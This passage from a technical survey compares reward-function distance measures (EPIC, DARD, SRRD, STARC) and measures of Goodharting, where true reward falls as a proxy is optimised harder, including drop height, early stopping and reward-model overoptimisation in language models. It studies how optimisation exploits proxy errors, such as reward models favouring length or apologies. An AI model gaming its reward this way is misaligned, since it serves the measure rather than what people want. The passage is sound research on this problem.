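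DARD also does poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because its formula subtracts these rewards from each other and most of what remains is noise. In PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments, a regression reward was 0.48 from the true reward under DARD with expert coverage, but only 0.03 under EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, neighbouring rewards differed more and the DARD distance fell to 0.05. EPIC's impossible transitions did little harm in PointMaze because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state and the regression reward depended on it only a little. But the policy trained on the regression reward earned −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the true reward, so EPIC's distance may have been too small.

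### Flaws in the theory

Wulfe and colleagues proved that shaping doesn't affect DARD, but they did not prove a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues object that, without one, two rewards might be close under DARD while the regret from swapping them is unlimited.

They trace some of the difficulty to DARD's last term, which depends on $s$ and $s'$ jointly, while shaping acts on them separately. As a result, a reward's DARD form, unlike its EPIC form, is not in general a shaped version of that reward. It is unclear whether the DARD form always orders policies the same way as the original reward, or whether two rewards can have the same DARD form without being shaped copies of each other. Applying the formula a second time may also change the result.

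DARD also uses the transition function only partially. It removes differences due to shaping but not those due to $S'$-redistribution, so it can still count a harmless difference as an error.

Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. Their example has three states and two actions, and both actions take the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards give 0 for every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, so the distance between them should be zero, but DARD makes it positive. If $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are independent and uniform, the distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

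This result depends on comparing the two rewards on impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues define DARD that way, with $s$ and $s'$ drawn independently, but Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used transitions from actual policies in their experiments. On the possible transitions of the cycle, both canonical rewards are 0, so their correlation is undefined and the example no longer works. The broader objection still holds, because in the corridor the jump from 2 to 5 affects the canonical value of the ordinary step from 3 to 4 even if the comparison includes only possible steps.

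### When most transitions are missing from the data

Wulfe and colleagues could query their learned rewards on any transition. Sometimes a researcher has only a dataset of transitions with their rewards, and most transitions, both possible and impossible, are missing from it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* addresses this case. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

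EPIC's usual estimate divides by the number of transitions it would need rather than the number in the data, so every missing transition counts as a reward of 0. In a small test with eight states, the rewards differed only by random shaping, with potentials of up to 20 in magnitude, so they should all have had the same canonical value. They did with complete data, but the standard deviation of the canonical values was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

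The paper's solution, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), replaces DARD's last term with the average reward for steps from all the starting states in the data to their successors. This leaves some shaping, which four extra terms remove. Two of the seven averages can still involve impossible steps, but the data will usually contain at least some of the transitions needed to compute them.

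The paper proves an upper limit on how much shaping survives when data is missing. Relative to the size of the reward, the limit for SRRD is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The comparison somewhat favours SRRD because its formula has more terms, and the paper divides the surviving shaping by a quantity that grows with the number of terms.

In simulations on a 20×20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, SRRD needed less data than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did little better than not removing the shaping. Another experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, based on rewards inferred from the trajectories or written by hand. It covered 28 combinations of domain and reward type, with domains including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than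 EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. DARD was more accurate than EPIC in only 12, so its advantage in the original experiments may not carry over to other data and tasks. However, neither experiment trained policies on the rewards, so they don't establish that SRRD is better at predicting how well a proxy will work.

Comparing whole trajectories also avoids the problem of missing transitions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation between a person's ordering of trajectories and their ordering by expected return under the reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) computes it from a finite set of human preferences between pairs of trajectories. The coefficient is 1 if the reward orders every pair as the person does and −1 if it reverses every pair. It needs neither a transition model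 nor rewards for impossible steps, but it can't detect errors in trajectories that nobody has ranked.

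## STARC: a distance tied to worst-case regret

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scaling but still count $S'$-redistribution as an error. Skalse and colleagues remove all three harmless differences, for a given environment, with a distance called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). They also prove more about STARC than anyone has proved about EPIC or DARD. They show that if the distance is small, no change of policy that keeps or raises the proxy reward can lose much true reward, and that if it is large, some such change does lose a lot.

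### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC is a family of distances, all of the form

$$d(R,\hat R)=m\left(\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))},\ \frac{c(\hat R)}{n(c(\hat R))}\right)$$

- The canonicalisation function $c$ removes shaping and $S'$-redistribution. It has to be linear, and it has to give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these two ways.
- The norm $n$ measures the size of the canonical reward, and dividing by it removes scaling. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
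- The metric $m$ measures the distance between the results. It can be any norm, or anything that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as an angle.

The most practical choice of $c$ is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$, computed with the same reward $R$. Any policy will do as long as it is the same for both rewards, and Skalse and colleagues use a random one. Averaging over the next state $S'$ removes $S'$-redistribution. The two value terms remove shaping, because adding a potential $\Phi$ lowers the value of each state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels the shaping bonus. The result is how much better action $a$ is than the average action of $\pi$ in that state, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage.

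Suppose a robot decides each day whether to deliver parcels or stay idle. The next day is sunny or rainy with equal probability, whatever the robot does. The true reward is 1 for delivering and 0 for idling, plus 10 if the next day is sunny and minus 10 if it is rainy. With $\gamma=0.9$, a random policy gets an average reward of 0.5 a day, so $V^\pi$ is 5 in either weather. The canonical reward is $1-5+0.9(5)=0.5$ for delivering and −0.5 for idling. The weather terms drop out of the canonical reward because they average to zero.

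The table gives the distances of two proxies from the true reward. The first still rewards deliveries but swaps the weather rewards, so that rain gives 10 and sun gives −10. The second keeps the weather rewards but gives 1 for idling and 0 for delivering. EPIC uses uniform distributions, and STARC uses VAL and half the $L_2$ distance, so that both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Proxy | Order of policies | EPIC | STARC |
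|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped weather payments | Same as true reward | 0.999 | 0 |
| Pays for idling | Reversed | 0.05 | 1 |

EPIC gets both proxies almost exactly wrong. DARD gives the same values here because all the transitions are possible. The weather example is contrived, but a learned reward could easily depend on something similar. For instance, a driving reward fitted to journey times might depend largely on traffic that the driver can't influence.

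Skalse and colleagues also define a minimal canonicalisation, which picks the smallest reward that differs from $R$ only by shaping and $S'$-redistribution. It gives tighter regret bounds but takes too much computation for experiments, so it is mainly useful in proofs. VAL, by contrast, needs only an estimate of $V^\pi$ and the ability to sample transitions.

### Rewards as directions

There is a geometric reason why this works. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits counting for less:

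$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s')=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ s_{t+1}=s')$$

The expected return is the sum of each entry of $\eta^\pi$ multiplied by the reward for that transition, so $J(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R$. The policy determines $\eta^\pi$, and $R$ is the list of rewards.

The delivery robot has eight possible transitions, so a reward for it consists of eight numbers. The only differences that matter between its policies are how often they deliver on sunny days and how often they deliver on rainy days. If the first day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, the policies' occupancy measures form a square in the eight-dimensional space. Its corners correspond to the policies that always deliver, never deliver, deliver only on sunny days and deliver only on rainy days.

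A reward ranks policies by how far they lie in a particular direction across this square. The true reward points diagonally, from the corner where the robot never delivers to the corner where it always does. A proxy that rewards deliveries only on sunny days points along one side of the square, 45 degrees away, and has a STARC distance of 0.38. The rewards for weather are perpendicular to the square, so they don't affect the ranking.

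In general, the occupancy measures form a many-sided solid with $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ dimensions, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the two rewards' directions across this solid.

The angle matters because a policy can move at right angles to the proxy's direction without changing the proxy reward. If the robot stops delivering on rainy days, its return under the sunny-day proxy stays the same, but the robot loses half of the true reward it could have earned. The wider the angle, the more true reward such a move can lose.

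### Soundness and completeness

Worst-case regret is the most true expected return that can be lost by switching from one policy to another whose proxy return is at least as high. If $J$ is the true expected return and $\hat J$ is the proxy's, this is the maximum of $J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)$ over all pairs of policies with $\hat J(\pi_2)\ge\hat J(\pi_1)$. The gap in true return between the best and worst policies is $\Delta=\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)$.

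A distance is **sound** if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any two rewards and every such pair of policies,

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\Delta\,d(R,\hat R)$$

This rules out false positives, where a proxy has a small distance but could lose a lot of true reward.

A distance is **complete** if there is a constant $L>0$ such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair has

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\ge L\,\Delta\,d(R,\hat R)$$

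This rules out false negatives, where a proxy has a large distance but could never do much damage. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies have the same expected return under each of them.

All STARC distances are sound and complete. To prove soundness, Skalse and colleagues start with two rewards that differ by at most $\delta$ on every transition. Any policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so switching to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly lowers the true return by at most twice that amount. They apply this bound to the normalised rewards and scale it back up to the size of the original reward. To prove completeness, they fit a small ball inside the solid of occupancy measures and choose two policies on opposite sides of it that have equal proxy returns but different true returns,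 like the robot with and without its rainy deliveries. The difference in true return grows with the angle between the rewards.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that the STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order.

Soundness and completeness together determine the distance almost uniquely, because any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors (they are bilipschitz equivalent). Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both sound and complete. The worst-case regret is at least $L_1\Delta d_1$ because $d_1$ is complete, and at most $U_2\Delta d_2$ because $d_2$ is sound, so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$. Swapping $d_1$ and $d_2$ gives a bound in the other direction.

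Two distances can disagree about which of two proxies is better even if one distance is always between half and twice the other. The constants also depend on the environment, and the theorems do not give practical values for them. Suppose no policy can reach a certain state more than once in a million runs. An unweighted $L_2$ distance counts an error there as much as the same error in a state that the robot visits every day. The distance is still complete, but only because the definition allows $L$ to be tiny.

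### How EPIC can have a regret bound and not be sound

EPIC has a regret bound for optimal policies, which Skalse and colleagues extend to every pair of policies covered by the definition of soundness. They also prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. The results are compatible because EPIC's bound grows with $\lVert R\rVert_2$, the size of the reward function, while soundness is defined by the loss relative to $\Delta$, the range of returns that policies can achieve.

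The proxy that rewards the robot for idling shows the difference. With weather rewards of 10, its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.05 and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is about 10. With weather rewards of 100, the distance drops to 0.005 and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ rises to about 100. The product stays at about 0.5, so the bound of Gleave and colleagues limits the regret to about 160 in both cases. The actual regret is 10, which is within the bound but is the largest regret possible, because the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0. Raising the weather rewards further can make the EPIC distance arbitrarily small without changing the regret.

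Skalse and colleagues argue for measuring the loss relative to the range of returns, because multiplying the true reward by a constant changes the absolute loss but not how serious it is. This seems right for a known environment.

But EPIC is meant for environments that may change, and if the robot could control the weather, the distance of 0.999 would be a good warning. Skalse and colleagues respond that a researcher can compute STARC in the environment where the system will operate just by sampling transitions from it. That works if the researcher has access to the new environment, or a good simulator of it, before deployment, but it doesn't help with changes that nobody expects.

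EPIC isn't an exact test across all environments either. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they order policies identically whatever the transition probabilities. Suppose one reward gives 1 for delivering on a sunny day if the next day is also sunny, and 0.01 if it rains. The other gives 0.01 if the next day is sunny and 1 if it rains. Both give 0 for everything else. Whatever determines the weather, only deliveries on sunny days are rewarded, so both rewards rank policies by how much they deliver on those days. Yet with $\gamma=0.9$ and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is about 0.76, which is larger than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards. EPIC therefore can't be complete, even under a definition that considers every environment at once. Nobody seems to have worked out the full set of differences that are harmless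 in every environment.

### A test of 223 distances

To see whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Each action could lead to about five of the states with a meaningful probability. They combined six ways of canonicalising, including leaving the reward unchanged, with various norms for the other two steps, which gave 223 pseudometrics, counting regret itself. They measured how well each correlated with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards.

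Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated. To produce pairs that were close together, Skalse and colleagues moved from one random reward to another in 16 steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. The 49,152 pairs therefore come from 3,072 random draws of two rewards in 192 environments.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| VAL without normalising, $L_2$ | 0.146 |
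| Plain $L_2$ distance | 0.304 |
| $L_2$ after normalising only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, $L_2$ norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, $L_1$ norms | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. That understates it a little, since raising the correlation from 0.778 to 0.856 reduces the unexplained variance in regret from about 39% to about 27%.

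The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonical form. Of the 36 STARC distances in the experiment, 15 had a lower correlation than the original EPIC, and the worst had 0.707. All 36 are sound and complete, so a researcher could not have used the theorems to identify the bad ones. DARD's canonical form reached 0.861 with different norms, slightly better than STARC with $L_2$ norms. EPIC's form reached 0.830 with its best norms and only 0.052 with its worst.

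The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance. It uses VAL's value terms without averaging over next states, so it doesn't remove $S'$-redistribution. However, it weights each transition by its probability when measuring the distance, which excludes impossible transitions and reduces the effect of unlikely ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may come close to removing $S'$-redistribution in practice.

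The experiment compared only optimal policies, so it didn't test worst-case regret as the theorems define it. Skalse and colleagues averaged the loss under the true reward from following the proxy's optimal policy and the loss under the proxy from following the true reward's optimal policy. This measure is closer to what the original EPIC theorem covers.

The random rewards probably also made EPIC look better than it would on rewards like the weather robot's. A reward in these environments has 4,096 numbers, but only 96 dimensions affect the order of policies. EPIC removes only the 32 dimensions for shaping, which leaves thousands of harmless ones in the comparison. Moving from one random reward towards another changes the harmless dimensions about as much as the important ones, so the EPIC distance is still a reasonable guide. A proxy that went wrong mainly in the harmless dimensions, or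 mainly in the important ones, would be a harder test.

### Estimating STARC in a continuous environment

A computer can calculate STARC exactly in a small environment. In a large one, it has to estimate $V^\pi$, usually with a neural network, and sample transitions. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC this way in Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments, for four proxies: a shaped copy of the true reward, a version with a second, less important target, a random reward, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They used VAL and did not halve the $L_2$ distance, so 0 means that two rewards are equivalent, about 1.41 that they are unrelated, and 2 that they are opposites.

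| Proxy | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the values are badly off. The shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward, yet its estimated distance is 0.90 rather than 0. The reward with a second target is rated almost as far from the true reward as a random one. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which they say can only increase the estimate because the calculation adds up absolute values. But this wouldn't explain why the estimate for the reversed reward was below 2. Errors in the two rewards' value estimates are probably unrelated, which would make any two rewards look more unrelated than they are and pull all the estimates towards 1.41.

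Either way, the result shows a practical disadvantage of VAL. DARD's potentials cancel even when its transition model is wrong, but VAL's cancel only as accurately as the network has learned $V^\pi$. A researcher ranking a few very different proxies could tolerate the resulting error. It would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to know whether a proxy was close enough to the true reward to be safe, or which of two good proxies was better.

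### Is it a complete answer?

The STARC paper claims to offer "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. The claim rests on the uniqueness theorem, so it is only as strong as the definitions of soundness and completeness. The paper describes its definition of regret as fairly strong and suggests that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. In a later summary, Skalse and colleagues give a better description, saying that STARC captures similarity for "one informative way" of formalising it.

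The proxy that ranks three outcomes A, C, B when the user prefers A, B, C shows how strong the definition is. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and the agent chooses one. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that always picks C also earns a proxy reward of 1, but a true reward of 0. Switching from the first policy to the second loses 75% of the range of true reward, and the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0.5. Yet a policy that fully optimises the proxy picks A and loses no true reward.

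A sound and complete distance must be large here because it has to allow for every move that doesn't lower the proxy reward, including moves that no training algorithm would make. This is useful if a researcher doesn't know how or how far someone will optimise the proxy. Someone who knows the starting policy and the training method may want a distance that ignores the moves no algorithm would make, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't rule one out.

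The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, and a single agent. Skalse and colleagues list continuous and multi-agent environments as open problems.

### Where researchers use it

STARC has been most useful in theory so far. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to study what happens when an algorithm infers a person's reward from their behaviour but has the wrong model of how people act on their rewards. The model is robust to this mistake, to within $\epsilon$, if the inferred reward is always within a STARC distance of $\epsilon$ of the true one. Under some conditions, this holds if and only if the person behaves as the model predicts for a reward within $\epsilon$ of their own.

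The same paper uses the $L_2$ distance between a reward and an altered version to bound their STARC distance. With the minimal canonicalisation and a scale from 0 to 1, the STARC distance is at most $\epsilon$ if the $L_2$ distance is at most $\sin(2\arcsin\epsilon)$ times the size of the original's canonical form. So an error of up to about 20% of that size keeps the STARC distance within 0.1. A large error doesn't imply a large STARC distance, because it may consist entirely of harmless differences.

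Researchers who train reward functions often use a simpler measure than STARC. For example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) evaluates its method, R4, with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. R4's learned rewards agreed with the environment's reward better than those of four earlier methods on two of three simulated robot tasks, scoring 0.72 for walking and 0.63 for standing. On the third task, running, R4 scored 0.60 and the best earlier method scored 0.88. The coefficient is much easier to compute than STARC because it needs no value function, but in this paper it covers only trajectories from training, while STARC covers every policy in the environment.

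That breadth becomes a problem with language models. In the one-step setting, VAL with a random policy subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each answer to it. With $L_2$ norms, STARC then becomes a Pearson distance that weights all possible answers equally. Almost all of these answers are gibberish that no trained model would produce. Researchers therefore have to sample more plausible answers, and the result depends on which ones they sample, just as an EPIC distance depends on its coverage distribution.

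## Goodhart measures: true reward lost as optimisation increases

Researchers can pick one training method, use it to optimise the proxy increasingly hard, and track the true reward along the way. The resulting score describes the whole curve of true reward against optimisation, whereas STARC compares a pair of reward functions and allows for every possible change of policy.

As optimisation increases, true reward often rises with the proxy at first, because the two are correlated for ordinary behaviour (some definitions of reward hacking require this correlation), and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call the fall Goodharting or, with language models, overoptimisation. The pattern fits Goodhart's law, which is named after Charles Goodhart for his work on British monetary policy and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."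 For example, exam results are a fair guide to what students know until the stakes are high enough for them to cheat.

### Optimisation pressure and drop height

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this fall in environments small enough to solve exactly. They control optimisation pressure with a number $\alpha>0$, in two ways:

- Maximal causal entropy adds $\alpha$ times the randomness (entropy) of the policy's choice of action to the proxy reward. The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the best policy is to random.
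- Boltzmann rationality picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest proxy return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The optimisation pressure is $\lambda=e^{-\alpha}$. The policy is random when $\lambda$ is near 0 and optimal for the proxy when $\lambda$ is near 1. Each policy is an exact solution at one level of pressure rather than a snapshot from a training run, so these curves can't show whether a proxy makes learning faster or slower.

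Karwowski and colleagues then rescale true returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The normalised drop height is how far the true return ends up below its peak:

$$\max_{\lambda}J(\pi_\lambda)-J(\pi_1)$$

If the true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop height is 0.2. The paper's formula would give −0.2, but drops are positive in its text.

The paper's appendix gives four alternative scores that use more of the curve. Simple integration multiplies the area under the curve before the peak by the area after it. Weighted correlation-anticorrelation combines how steadily the true return rises before the peak with how steadily it falls afterwards. Regression angle is similar but uses straight lines fitted to the two sides. Relative weighted integration compares the curve with the one from optimising the true reward, and multiplies the gaps before and after the peak.

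All five scores were highly correlated on a dataset of 40,000 cases, so Karwowski and colleagues used the simplest, drop height. Some of the other scores also behave oddly. Simple integration, as printed, gives a larger score if the true return stays high after the peak than if it collapses. Relative weighted integration uses the absolute size of the gap, so it ignores whether the proxy's policy earns more or less true reward than the comparison policy.

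### How often the true reward falls

The main experiment covered grids of up to 14×14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random rewards and set some of their values to zero. They took one as the true reward and made ten proxies by moving from it towards the other. True reward dropped as optimisation increased in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The drops were less severe for agents that discounted the future heavily.

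This shows that Goodharting doesn't need an elaborate environment or a badly designed reward. The 19.3% figure isn't an estimate for real proxies, because it depends on how Karwowski and colleagues mixed close and distant proxies, and it counts a drop of any size. Designers' mistakes are also unlikely to look like steps towards a random reward.

### Why it falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with the geometry behind STARC, in which policies form a many-sided solid and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, which starts in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches the boundary of the solid, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

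The delivery robot and its square of policies from the STARC example can be reused here. Suppose the true reward for a delivery is 1 on a sunny day and −0.5 on a rainy day, because the parcels get wet. The proxy gives 1 on a sunny day and 0.5 on a rainy day.

| Stage | Sunny-day deliveries | Rainy-day deliveries | True return, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Path reaches the boundary | 100% | 75% | 0.75 |
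| Proxy fully optimised | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The proxy is wrong about rainy days from the start, but at first the extra sunny deliveries more than make up for it. Once the robot delivers on every sunny day, it can raise the proxy reward only by delivering more wet parcels. The drop height is 0.08 if the path follows the boundary exactly. With either of the paper's ways of applying optimisation pressure, the path cuts the corner and the drop is only 0.03.

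The true reward can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction the boundary faces, so proxies at a small angle to the true reward cause fewer drops. Here the two angles are 53 and 27 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the angle between the proxy and that direction shrinks with each turn, so a drop becomes more likely as optimisation increases.

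### Bad proxies with perfect scores

With every delivery worth 1 again, optimising the proxy that rewards only sunny deliveries raises the true return from 0.5 to 0.75. The return stays there because the proxy neither rewards nor penalises rainy deliveries. The drop height is zero, a perfect score, although the robot misses a quarter of the possible return and the STARC distance is 0.38.

In a milder version of the wet-parcel proxy, a rainy delivery is worth −0.1 and the proxy gives +0.1. Its STARC distance is only about 0.10, and the robot ends up with 91% of the possible return. But true reward drops slightly as optimisation increases, so this proxy scores worse on drop height than the previous example.

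A proxy that gives the same reward for everything also has a drop height of zero, because optimising it never changes the policy. Drop height therefore ignores many errors that the distance measures count, but it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from those that keep the true reward low throughout optimisation. Anyone using it also needs to report the final true return.

### Stopping before the drop

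If a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, it is possible to stop training before any drop. Write $\hat J$ for the proxy return, $\eta$ for the occupancy measure (the policy's position in the solid) and $M\hat R$ for the part of the proxy reward that points along the solid. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

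$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M\hat R\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of movement. It is largest when the path follows the proxy's direction and shrinks as the path turns away. Below the threshold, the angle between the path and the proxy is more than $90°-\theta$, so at least one reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall if training continued. Above the threshold, all rewards within $\theta$ of the proxy are still rising.

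In the wet-parcel example, the gain is largest on the robot's first stretch and falls to 45% of that maximum along the boundary. With $\theta=53°$, the threshold is 80% of the maximum, so training stops at the boundary, where true reward peaks. With $\theta=20°$, the threshold is 34%, so training continues to the end.

The rule avoids a drop in true return for every possible true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of movement never increases, as in steepest ascent, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true return. If $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

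The rule is pessimistic, and this can be expensive. If the robot's proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the boundary would have lost 0.08 of the true return, as much as it saves when the parcels get wet. In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. These are the losses under maximal causal entropy:

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
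| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliffs | 44% | 44% |

Among the proxies that caused a drop in true reward, stopping early lost less reward when the drop was larger. The fitted line crosses zero at a drop height of about 0.21, so stopping early increased true reward on average only when it prevented a drop of more than about a fifth of the range. This threshold is rough, because the line explains only 23% of the variation. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping where avoiding a drop is essential.

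Designers also need to know the angle $\theta$, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the training data or from a costly source of true rewards, such as expert judgement. But in the Reacher test of STARC, the estimated distance between the true reward and a harmlessly shaped copy of it corresponded to an angle of roughly 53 degrees. A designer who trusted that estimate would stop optimising a perfect proxy far too early.

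### The gold reward model

Nobody can list all the policies of a language model, and asking people to rate answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and optimised against each proxy. Since the gold model served as the true reward, they could compute the true reward of any answer.

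They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was a sponge, and the best of 100 was a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on individual questions are erratic (the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many questions give smooth curves.

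Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original policies. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. For best-of-n it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ for its square root, the gain in gold score follows

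$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one that Karwowski and colleagues use for randomness. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

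With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the true reward from best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt and falls back to its starting value at about 200 billion. Best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation, and people are unlikely to sample that many answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. They expect it to fail at zero because its slope there is infinite.

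### What the two coefficients measure

$\alpha$ sets the early gain in gold score, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues connect the two with different kinds of error.

The first kind is random noise. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing lucky ones. When both are normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

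$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, the gold score rises by half of any improvement in the proxy score. Noise like this therefore lowers $\alpha$ but can't make the gold score fall.

A fall therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

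Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on proxy size. A larger proxy therefore helped mainly under heavy optimisation, where a test on ordinary answers is least informative. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

KL divergence can't be used to directly compare optimisation pressure between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same improvement. Plotted against proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to prevent overoptimisation. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping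 early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work has measured

The 2022 numbers come from GPT-3 models, but the rise and fall appears in later systems too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a peak than for any exact formula.

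Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that proxies with equal losses on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested a similar idea with ranking accuracy. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. With one gold model, best-of-n caused almost no drop in the gold score. With another, the gold score clearly fell for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies scored by the first gold model.

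Wen and colleagues score a proxy with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

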